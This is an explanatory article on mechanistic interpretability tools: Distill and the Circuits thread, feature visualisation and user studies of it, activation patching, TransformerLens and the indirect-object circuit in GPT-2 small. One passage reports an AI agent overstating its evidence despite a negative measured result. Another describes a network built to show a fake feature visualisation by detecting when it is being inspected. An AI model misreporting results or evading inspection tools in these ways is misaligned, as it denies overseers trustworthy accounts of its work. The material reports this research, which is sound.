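# Open Tools and Interactive Explanations in the Growth of Mechanistic Interpretability

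## What the field studies and what its tools do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by an automatic training process. Engineers design that process, but they do not write the procedure that the network ends up following, and they usually do not know what it is. For example, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and did it with a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The paper compares the field's work to reverse engineering an engine or software. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

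Much of this work has been released as interactive articles, open code, course notebooks and public websites, which anyone with a browser can use. These tools brought newcomers, people without an established post in the field, into interpretability research. It is less clear how much the tools helped them understand networks, and how much they made it easy to produce confident claims that later failed. The answer depends on what counts as a test, which depends on what there is inside a network to test.

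### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most of the field's work concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for non-experts, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

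The largest version of GPT-2, an older model that researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It converts each input token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes the vectors through 48 layers. An output step, the unembedding, then converts the final vector at each position into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. To write a sentence, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

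The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write out the arithmetic. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Because each component only adds, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the components have written so far. A researcher can therefore ask how much of the final score for "Rome" came from one particular component, which would be much harder if each layer overwrote the last.

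Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It takes the dot product of each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the query, and applies the softmax to get weights that sum to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original size.

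### Neurons, features and circuits

Each entry in that hidden layer is a neuron, and neurons were the obvious place to start. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an interactive article in the online journal *Distill*, examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some had a plain meaning, such as a family of neurons that each responded to curves in a different orientation. Others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. One fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make a network's wiring much harder to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

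Researchers therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes internally) that they take to represent one property of the input. It may line up with one neuron, as with the curve detectors, or spread across many. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no such neuron, and the network instead spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs.

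They named this superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together. Superposition is a good explanation of polysemantic neurons but perhaps not the only one. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons formed even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

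The word "feature" has a loose sense and a strict one. Olah and colleagues use it for any quantity computed from the input, typically a direction, and treat whether it means anything as a separate claim. For Barez and colleagues, the activation must predict the presence of a concept, and changing it must change the behaviour that goes with that concept. People often use the word for things that don't meet this stricter standard. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary, produce thousands of features, and the survey warns that many of them may be non-causal or illusory.

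A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task. The standard example in language models consists of two attention heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates it with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again. An early head copies information about each token one position forward, so the position of "Sally" carries a record that "Aunt" came before it. When "Aunt" appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, finds the position with that record and raises the score for "Sally" as the next token. This pair of heads is enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model without MLPs, but the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

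### Observing a model and intervening on it

Some techniques only read a network's state. The simplest is to collect the inputs that make a neuron or feature respond most strongly and see what they have in common. Another is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020. It applies the model's output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which turns that layer's state into a ranking of words.

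In nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), GPT-2 processes an abstract that contains the words "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive". After the fragment "aut", an intermediate layer ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers ranked the correct "oregressive" first. Nostalgebraist warned that the logit lens shows only some of what is in the activations. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, later found that the logit lens failed to give plausible readings on other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

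Even a perfect reading of a model's activations would not show which information the model used to reach its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". While the model processes the prompt, its activations hold the facts that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence concerns a location. A good enough instrument might read off any of these, but information can be present in an activation without affecting the answer. Similarly, attention maps show where a head may be drawing information from, but not whether the output depends on that information.

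To find out, someone has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. There are three common ways of doing so.

- **Ablation** removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average. It is crude, because it removes everything the component carried, whether or not it matters to the question.
- **Activation patching** copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was carrying the identity of the landmark.
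- **Steering** adds or amplifies a feature during a run. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes chat models towards or away from refusing requests.

An intervention of this kind supports a causal claim because everything else about the run stays the same, but the claim is narrow. A patching experiment detects only what differs between its two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that handle the difference between the two people, but misses any that establish that the answer is a country. The result also holds only for prompts like those in the experiment. Steering has a similar limit. Pushing along the refusal direction changes how often a model refuses, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

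A single intervention can also mislead the experimenter about the prompt it was run on. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, ablating one has little effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. In real models, some "backup" heads become active only when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. If an answer needs both heads, restoring only one in a corrupted run achieves nothing, although both matter. Restoring activations therefore tests whether they are sufficient, while disrupting them tests whether they are necessary, and neither result implies the other. Results also depend on the details of the procedure. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that when a prompt is corrupted with random noise, the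 model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than in an influential earlier study.

Supporting a claim about a whole circuit therefore takes much more work. The researcher must assemble a wide range of prompts, disrupt everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the behaviour still occurs. Even then, Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

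Beginners find it hard to turn observations into experiments. Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a notebook for running the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. Of the ten who finished, nine found something potentially interesting using their own prompts. One listed male and female pairs such as "actor: actress", ended with "pilot:", and saw "steward" rank highly in intermediate layers. That student could not see how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this result. The group wrote single prompts easily but struggled to design experiments.

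### Five kinds of tool

Interactive articles, such as those in *Distill*, put diagrams that the reader can operate next to the claims they illustrate. Code libraries such as TransformerLens let users read or change a model's activations at chosen points through small functions called hooks. Notebooks and courses, such as the ARENA curriculum, combine explanation with code that the learner runs and alters. Feature and circuit websites, such as Neuronpedia, let visitors browse features and trace the influences between them without writing code. Explainers such as Transformer Explainer, which runs GPT-2 in the browser, teach the public how a transformer works.

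### Three measures

One way to judge these tools is by how many people entered the field and who they were, but the available counts are of papers rather than people. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found 13 main-track papers on mechanistic interpretability at five large AI conferences in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The total number of papers at those conferences rose from 12,121 to 19,800 over the same period, so the topic's share grew from about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

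That is fast growth from a very small base, but it is weak evidence of the tools' effect. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in computer science papers between 2010 and 2025 to more people publishing, so we could expect any subfield to gain some researchers. Papers on language models at the same five conferences roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and curiosity about those models would have led people to study their internals even without good notebooks. Showing that a tool brought people into the field requires evidence about individuals, such as what course graduates went on to do.

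A second measure is the spread of ideas, methods and example models into other people's work. *Zoom In* did extremely well by this measure. It introduced or passed on the terms "features", "circuits", "polysemantic neurons" and "superposition", and six years later Barez and colleagues' survey organises its opening chapters around them.

The third is survival, meaning which claims held up under harder tests. The central test is faithfulness, or how well a proposed explanation matches what the model computes, as measured by interventions. A result must also reappear under a different random seed or a reworded prompt. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of method on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that none meets all three conditions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that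 researchers publish each claim in a standard machine-readable form, so that others can recompute its scores automatically.

The number of papers and the spread of their ideas can both rise without more of those ideas surviving tests. A paper is counted when a conference accepts it, and an idea has spread once other people use it, whether or not it is true. Superposition, for example, became part of the field's basic vocabulary while remaining a hypothesis. Tests come later, take more work and bring less credit. A tool can help researchers find a suggestive pattern quickly, but they still need to run baselines, vary the prompts and report cases where the pattern failed. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's standing problems, and add that current practice rewards explanations more for being persuasive than for being faithful.

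AI agents can make the same error. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' interpretability studies by rerunning their code. In one study of a well-known language-model circuit, the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its account, although it had measured the circuit's performance at −4.2 per cent.

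## Interactive articles: Distill and the Circuits threads

Readers can catch an overclaim like that one more easily if they can examine the evidence behind it. Bret Victor, an interface designer, wanted to build whole articles around this idea. In *Explorable Explanations*, Victor (2011) complained that a page of text displays only the author's argument, so a reader who doubts an assumption can't try a different one. One of his examples was a Californian ballot proposal to fund state parks with an $18 charge on car registrations. Readers could drag the $18 up or down and watch the parks' budget and attendance change in the next paragraph. Another example was a digital audio filter. By moving its controls, readers could see that the formula in the text was only an approximation, and where it failed.

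Victor thought an explorable explanation needs both interactivity and an author who makes an argument and guides the reader through it. Most interactive widgets leave people to work things out for themselves.

### From blog posts to a journal

Chris Olah was meanwhile writing illustrated blog posts about neural networks. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), he examined what networks do by looking at low-dimensional ones, which are much easier to explore than large networks. *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025) drew on that post, although Olah had largely moved on from its approach. In a discussion of the 2025 article, he commented that topology had helped little in a decade of trying to understand networks.

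*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) argued that research fields neglect explanation and that this creates more work later. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If N researchers all try to follow one another's work, each spends roughly a + bN in effort, where a is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and b the effort of understanding one other person's. As the field grows, bN becomes the larger term, and people limit it by specialising. Extra effort in explaining can therefore save a great deal of effort in understanding. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total. Olah and Carter called this work distillation. They thought many people wanted to do it, but that it offered no career path because colleagues did not count it as research. AI safety researchers adopted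 the term, and *Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020), a reference page on their Alignment Forum, quotes the essay.

The journal *Distill* was meant to earn academic credit for interactive work. Its front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, criticized academic publishing for its reliance on the PDF and said that people who made interactive work had to present it through a conventional "proxy" paper to get credit. The journal offered peer review, entries in Google Scholar and $10,000 prizes. According to its guidelines, a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. Editors handled reviews on the code-hosting site GitHub and made them public when an article appeared.

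The journal's link with Google drew comment from the start. Mullenbach (2017), in *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, described the project as "set in motion by Google Brain", one of Google's research groups, and connected a Twitter discussion of it with a wider worry that researchers without large computing budgets were being shut out. The editors' closing statement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), acknowledged complaints that too many articles had editors as authors. The journal drew on a small group. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five papers for that year, and Olah or Carter was an author of three. The group stayed small after moving to OpenAI, where all six of the authors credited on *Zoom In* worked when it appeared in 2020.

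### Making an image by optimisation

*Distill*'s best-known pictures came from feature visualisation, a technique for finding out what a unit inside an image classifier responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explained how to do it well. The software starts with random noise and runs it through the network. For every pixel, it calculates which small change would raise the unit's activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly in those directions and repeats the process. If x is the image, a(x) the unit's activation and η a small step size, each step is

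x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x)

Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The unit is usually a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the image, and a(x) is its average activation over those positions.

This simple version doesn't work because it produces noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suppressed them in two ways. Before each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, so that only patterns that survived small movements could build up. They also adjusted the strengths of the wave patterns that make up an image, rather than the pixels, which reduced fine-grained noise. Most of the article's images took 2,560 steps.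 Other researchers had added a learned model of what real photographs look like. That gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the added model.

Optimising an image to excite a unit is much harder than searching a dataset for the photographs that excite it most, but it helps separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation.

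A single optimised image can still mislead. For one unit, the method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Generating several images at once, and favouring differences between them, produced some with no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

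### The Circuits thread and neuron 3b:379

In March 2020, *Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a new kind of publication. *Distill* invited short articles on individual circuits or small families of neurons in InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 neurons, and described the content as early-stage exploratory research. Anyone could join the discussion on an open Slack channel, suggest an article or ask for a small project. Earlier authors in the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in if they disagreed. The thread gave newcomers a place to watch research and talk to the people doing it, and the Slack channel soon had more than 300 members. Few newcomers became authors, however, and the thread came to nine articles with nine listed authors.

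*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most thorough article, examines a family of ten neurons that respond to curves and concentrates on one of them, 3b:379. Its main interactive figure shows small image crops from ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train InceptionV1. The crops are sorted by how strongly they activated the neuron and sampled randomly at each level. Those at the top contain clear curves in the neuron's preferred orientation. Further down, the curves are too flat or slightly rotated, and crops near zero mostly show straight lines. The strongest negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

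The quilt is much better evidence than the row of strongest examples that papers often print. The neuron fires on only 11 per cent of crops, and rarely strongly, so a reader who saw just the top row would not see its usual behaviour. Readers can also notice awkward cases in the quilt. Many of the strongest crops show clocks, so perhaps the neuron detects clocks.

Clicking the quilt replaces the photographs with pictures of what drove the neuron in each one. Before its final step, which sets negative values to zero, the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. The authors could therefore multiply each earlier neuron's activation by its weight to get that neuron's contribution, and then use feature visualisation to draw an image that excites the neurons that contributed most. They concluded from these drawings that the neuron was responding to curves in the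 crops, not to something that merely accompanied them. The click is mainly a convenience, since a PDF could print both versions side by side. The more useful addition was code for reproducing the figures in Colab, Google's online notebook service, where a reader could examine a different neuron.

The authors still made many choices for readers. They picked the neuron and drew the contributions in transparent grey because non-experts found that easier to read. They ignored the signs, so a pattern that suppressed the neuron looks just like one that excited it. For the main statistical test, Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, sorted more than 800 crops by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves in an opposing orientation, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. Curves dominated the strong activations, but most of the crops he labelled as curves seemed to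 activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The authors attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They did not publish a precision–recall curve, the usual way to show how many true cases a detector misses. When they weighted each crop by the size of its activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total.

They suggested that much of the rest came from faint curves Cammarata had overlooked, since the contribution drawings showed curves in many of those crops. That argument is partly circular. *Zoom In* reports that these neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, so a drawing of whatever excited the neuron will tend to contain curves, whether or not a person would find one in the photograph.

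Other experiments in the article don't depend on anyone's labels. The authors drew artificial curves of varying radius and orientation and measured the response, which rose as high as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the angles became rounder. The same experiment exposed a weakness, because barely perceptible changes to a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. *Curve Circuits* (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the authors' account of the mechanism, and its artificial neurons responded to test curves much as the real ones did. This is good evidence that the account is roughly right, and like the other results here, it doesn't depend on interactive features.

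An interactive figure can also lead researchers to an unplanned test. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) recorded one activation vector from each of a million photographs, arranged the vectors on a flat map with similar ones close together, and drew a feature visualisation for each cell of a grid. On the map for "great white shark", they noticed a detector that also supported "baseball", apparently because red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the image as a great white shark. Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 photographs, about two in five images changed to the intended class.

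The authors said they had cherry-picked some of their comparisons, and they put a playground below where readers could look up others. Readers still could not see how much the map depended on its settings, and the authors acknowledged that a different grid size or layout algorithm could change the picture and hide important features.

### Do the images help people predict a unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in Tübingen tested how well feature visualisation helps people predict what activates a unit. They showed ten participants reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. With optimised images as references, participants were right 82 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With ordinary photographs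 that strongly activated the unit, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered faster.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap widened to 72 versus 91 per cent. Experts did no better than lay participants. Units the researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples were unusually favourable.

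Photographs might have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that natural images are the right test because people want explanations of how networks handle them. They also acknowledged using only extreme cases, which made the task as easy as possible.

Their experiment did not address the main argument for optimisation, that it separates causes from correlates. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a square of averaged colour, such as grey-brown. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye, and not to its whole face, should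 do well at this task.

The researchers recruited 323 people online. Accuracy was 60 per cent for those who saw no reference images, 67 per cent for those who saw optimised images, and between 66 and 67 per cent for those who saw photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and optimised images. The optimised images therefore helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. The result for the mixture matters most for the Circuits thread, because Cammarata and colleagues had written that feature visualisations and dataset examples together usually reveal a neuron's main function at a glance.

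Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether feature visualisations could be plainly wrong. They built a unit that responded to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation showed a doughnut. To do this, they added a small classifier that detected whether the input was a photograph or an image under optimisation, and used it to switch between a feather unit and a doughnut unit. Doing the same for every unit in InceptionV1's last layer reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

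Nobody had tampered with the networks in the *Distill* articles, so this finding shows only what is possible. A second finding applies more directly because it concerns ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues found that these networks process feature visualisations through largely different units from natural images of the same class. They still considered the technique useful, but not as an explanation of how a network processes photographs.

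Before any of these three papers appeared, Olah and colleagues had argued in *Zoom In* that user studies measure whether a method is useful to people. They wanted claims about a network that could turn out to be false, such as a prediction of what will change when someone edits its weights. This is a fair defence of the curve detector research, which relies on artificial stimuli and hand-set weights as well as pictures, but a weaker defence of the pictures themselves. If an image is supposed to show readers what causes a unit to fire, it is reasonable to test whether they can use it to predict the unit's behaviour, and ordinary photographs did at least as well on that test.

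### Why *Distill* closed

*Distill* stopped accepting submissions in July 2021. In *Distill Hiatus*, its editors wrote that they no longer believed the journal's founding theory that a proper venue would win academic credit for interactive work. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and publication in a journal did not change the minds of conservative ones. They saw the bottleneck as the effort and rare combination of scientific and design skill that such articles required, not the lack of a venue.

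Distill's editors, who were volunteers with other jobs, spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving diagrams and prose. This was awkward because they might later have to reject work by authors they had mentored. Some authors offered them co-authorship, which would have rewarded the work but compromised their independence. Editors also held back several of their own articles because critics saw the journal as a way to promote its editors. Several volunteers burned out, reviews slowed, and the team decided to preserve the journal as it was instead of handing it to someone else.

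This is the editors' own account, and they gave no figures on careers or institutions to support it. Their point about effort is easy to believe, though, because a journal that needs 100 hours from its authors and sometimes another 50 from an editor will not publish much.

The interactive parts may also have mattered less to the spread of ideas than the effort of making them suggests. A Princeton course site hosts Olah and colleagues' article as a 36-page PDF, which keeps the vocabulary and argument but loses the moving diagrams.

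### Publishing without a journal

The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, using *Distill*'s free template. Authors could then post an article as soon as they were satisfied with it, whereas *Distill* allowed one to four weeks for a first assessment and roughly one to three months for peer review. They could still ask colleagues for comments, and the editors thought this informal review was often quicker and more constructive than formal review.

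They acknowledged that, in return, journals offer some protection against results that don't reproduce, filter papers for readers, give feedback to junior researchers who have no other source of it, and press rival groups to answer one another's criticisms. *Distill* had also found outsiders to judge its editors' work, whereas an author who asks friends for comments chooses the critics and can ignore them. Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher, handled the review of *Feature Visualization*, and Phillip Isola served as acting editor for the activation atlas article.

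Formal review did not settle the most important question about feature visualisation, however. Three anonymous reviewers read the 2017 article, but the experiments that undercut its case for optimised images came three and four years later. Openness helped more than review did, because the Tübingen group could run those experiments using a public method and network. Borowski and colleagues also thanked Olah for answering questions on *Distill*'s Slack. Self-publication need not prevent that kind of checking if authors release enough for strangers to work with. It does remove the independent reviewer who can reject an article before it appears, and newcomers probably miss that reviewer more than established researchers do.

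Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His team there continued the series on its own website as the Transformer Circuits thread, which studies language models. By 2025 its articles included attribution graphs, clickable diagrams of how features are estimated to influence one another in producing a particular output. Other laboratories publish in a similar way. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the assumption that features are straight directions. In its example, a model tracks the position of a car on a hill. Moving the model's activations in a straight line from those for one position to those for another sometimes garbled the output or made the car jump to a third position.

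In a 2024 postscript to *Explorable Explanations*, Victor recommended *Distill* but observed that almost all the articles people now call explorable are meant to teach. Victor had wanted written arguments whose models readers could edit to rebut the author. The first Circuits thread came fairly close to this, because InceptionV1 was public and readers could rerun the figures. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so readers of its articles can explore only the results the company has chosen to publish. To run their own experiments, they need a model they can download and software that gives them access to its internals.

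## Code libraries that open up a model's internals

An open model comes with its weights and the code that runs them, but that code normally returns only the final logits. It computes activations along the way and discards them after use. To ablate or patch an activation, a researcher has to intercept it while the model is running. Researchers usually do this with a hook, a small function attached to a named point inside the model.

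The model runs as normal until it reaches that point and computes a tensor, a block of numbers covering every prompt and token position. The software then passes the tensor to the function. If the function copies the tensor and returns nothing, the researcher has a record of the activation and the run continues unchanged. If the function returns a different tensor, every later layer computes from the replacement. Ablation replaces the tensor with zeros or an average, activation patching replaces it with one saved from another run, and steering replaces it with the original plus an added direction.

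PyTorch, the open-source library that most researchers use to build networks, has built-in hooks. They attach to whole layers, so they show what enters and leaves a layer. Values computed inside a layer, such as the attention pattern of a single head, are harder to reach.

### Garçon and the time to first plot

PyTorch hooks in a notebook are good enough for a small model. They become impractical when the model is too large for one computer, because the activation a researcher wants may be on a different machine from the notebook. Anthropic built an internal tool called Garçon to deal with this, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in an article released alongside the company's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

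A Garçon user launches a server, which loads the model across as many processors as it needs, and then connects to it from a notebook. The user sends hook functions to the server, which runs each one on the processor that holds the relevant part of the model. This avoids moving a lot of data. For instance, researchers may run millions of examples through a model to find the ten tokens that activate each neuron most. A hook can keep a running top ten on the same processor as the neurons and send back only the final list, which is orders of magnitude faster than returning every activation.

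Elhage and colleagues borrowed the measure "time to first plot" from users of the programming language Julia. It is how long someone waits for a new experiment to produce its first graph. Deep learning researchers often overlook this delay because training a large model takes so long anyway. But interpretability researchers run many small experiments, and loading even a mid-sized model for each one is a nuisance. A Garçon server can keep a popular model loaded between experiments. The team came to use Garçon for nearly all its interpretability work, including on models small enough to run in a notebook. Time to first plot doesn't include the time spent on later controls that show whether the graph means anything.

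Anthropic did not release the software because it depended on the company's own model code and computing systems, but the article explained the design in enough detail for others to imitate it.

### TransformerLens

After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team for independent research, Neel Nanda found plenty of free software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 to try to fill that gap. In the library's introduction, Nanda credits Anthropic's Garçon tool as the inspiration for its core features. Nanda also encourages newcomers to try the field's open problems, many of which need only a small model and a Colab notebook.

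Two commands do most of the work. One, `run_with_cache`, runs the model and saves every activation. The other, `run_with_hooks`, runs it with hooks attached for that run only. TransformerLens places a hook point around each activation, including those inside a layer, so users can reach an attention pattern as easily as a layer's output. Nanda introduces both commands in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, where the first intervention removes one attention head from layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Stripped down, the hook is three lines long:

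```
def remove_head(value, hook):
    value[:, :, 8, :] = 0
    return value
```

The four slots in the brackets stand for the prompt, the token position, the head and the entries of that head's vector, so the middle line sets head 8 to zero everywhere and leaves the other eleven heads unchanged. This raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, from 3.999 to 5.453 on the opening sentence of the GPT-2 paper's abstract.

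The notebook's text describes this as removing head 7. The code would run equally well with either number, so a reader who trusted the text would record a result about the wrong head. Nanda also warns that hooks can silently alter later runs, because they stay attached to a model until something removes them. `run_with_hooks` normally removes them, but a hook can remain if its function crashes partway through.

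Hooks that only read activations are also useful. To look for induction heads, Nanda generates 50 random tokens, repeats the sequence and runs GPT-2 small on both copies together. The model can predict the second half only by copying the first. A head that consistently attends 49 places back, to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence, is therefore probably an induction head.

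Nanda wanted the gap between having an idea and seeing the result to be so short that research would feel like play.

### A patching experiment in numbers

The usual practice example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the giver.

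They measured performance mainly by the logit difference, which for this sentence is

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive value means that the model assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The softmax turns a difference of d into a probability ratio of e^d, so a difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3 per cent of the time.

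The measure uses only the two names, which conveniently leaves out whatever the model does to work out that a name should come next. It can also make the model look better at the task than it is. The right name received an average probability of only 49 per cent, since sentences like these can also continue with "the" or "them". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task was 79.7 per cent, presumably because the right name had to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

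In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, Nanda ran a patching experiment on eight prompts, made up of four sentences in two versions each, with the names swapped. One clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the bag instead, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John".

1. Run the clean prompts and save all the activations.
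2. Run the corrupted prompts with a hook at one point, for example on the residual stream entering layer 5 at the position of the giver's name. The hook replaces what it finds there with the saved clean value.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and measure the logit difference, still counting the clean prompt's answer as the right one.
4. Repeat for every layer and token position. With 12 layers and 15 positions, that takes 180 runs.

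The average logit difference was 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. The two figures mirror each other because both sets contain the same eight prompts, paired with opposite answers. To make results comparable, Nanda converted each patched logit difference into a normalised score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The denominator here is 3.55 − (−3.55) = 7.10. If patching one activation raises the logit difference to 3.20, the score is (3.20 + 3.55) / 7.10 = 0.95, so this activation alone is enough to restore nearly all the clean behaviour. If the patched value is −3.50, the score is 0.01. Inserting the clean activation changed almost nothing, either because it carries nothing relevant or because it has an effect only in combination with others. A patched value of −4.20 gives a score of −0.09, meaning that the clean activation pushed the model further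 towards the wrong name. The score exceeds 1 when the logit difference is higher in the patched run than in the clean one. A score of 0.5 means that the logit difference is zero and the model has no preference between the names, not that the patch has restored half the mechanism.

In Nanda's results, the scores are high at the giver's name in the early layers and near zero almost everywhere else. Around layers 7 and 8, the high scores move to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. The first high score is guaranteed because the giver's name is the only token that differs between the two prompts, so replacing its starting vector turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. The later move is informative because it shows roughly where the model passes on what it has computed about the repeated name.

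Patching the 144 attention heads one at a time narrowed this down further. The ten heads with the largest effects fell into early, middle and late groups. Two of the late heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Patching in the clean output of either head gives a negative patching score, because that output lowers the score of "Mary".

### The circuit behind the example

Wang and colleagues, mostly at the research group Redwood Research, had already explained what these groups do. In their account, GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the final position, where they turn the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary"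 and copy it into the output.

The whole circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. Two of these classes, previous token heads and induction heads, provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they reduce the model's confidence so that it has a lower loss when it is wrong. Backup name movers take over when someone ablates the regular ones.

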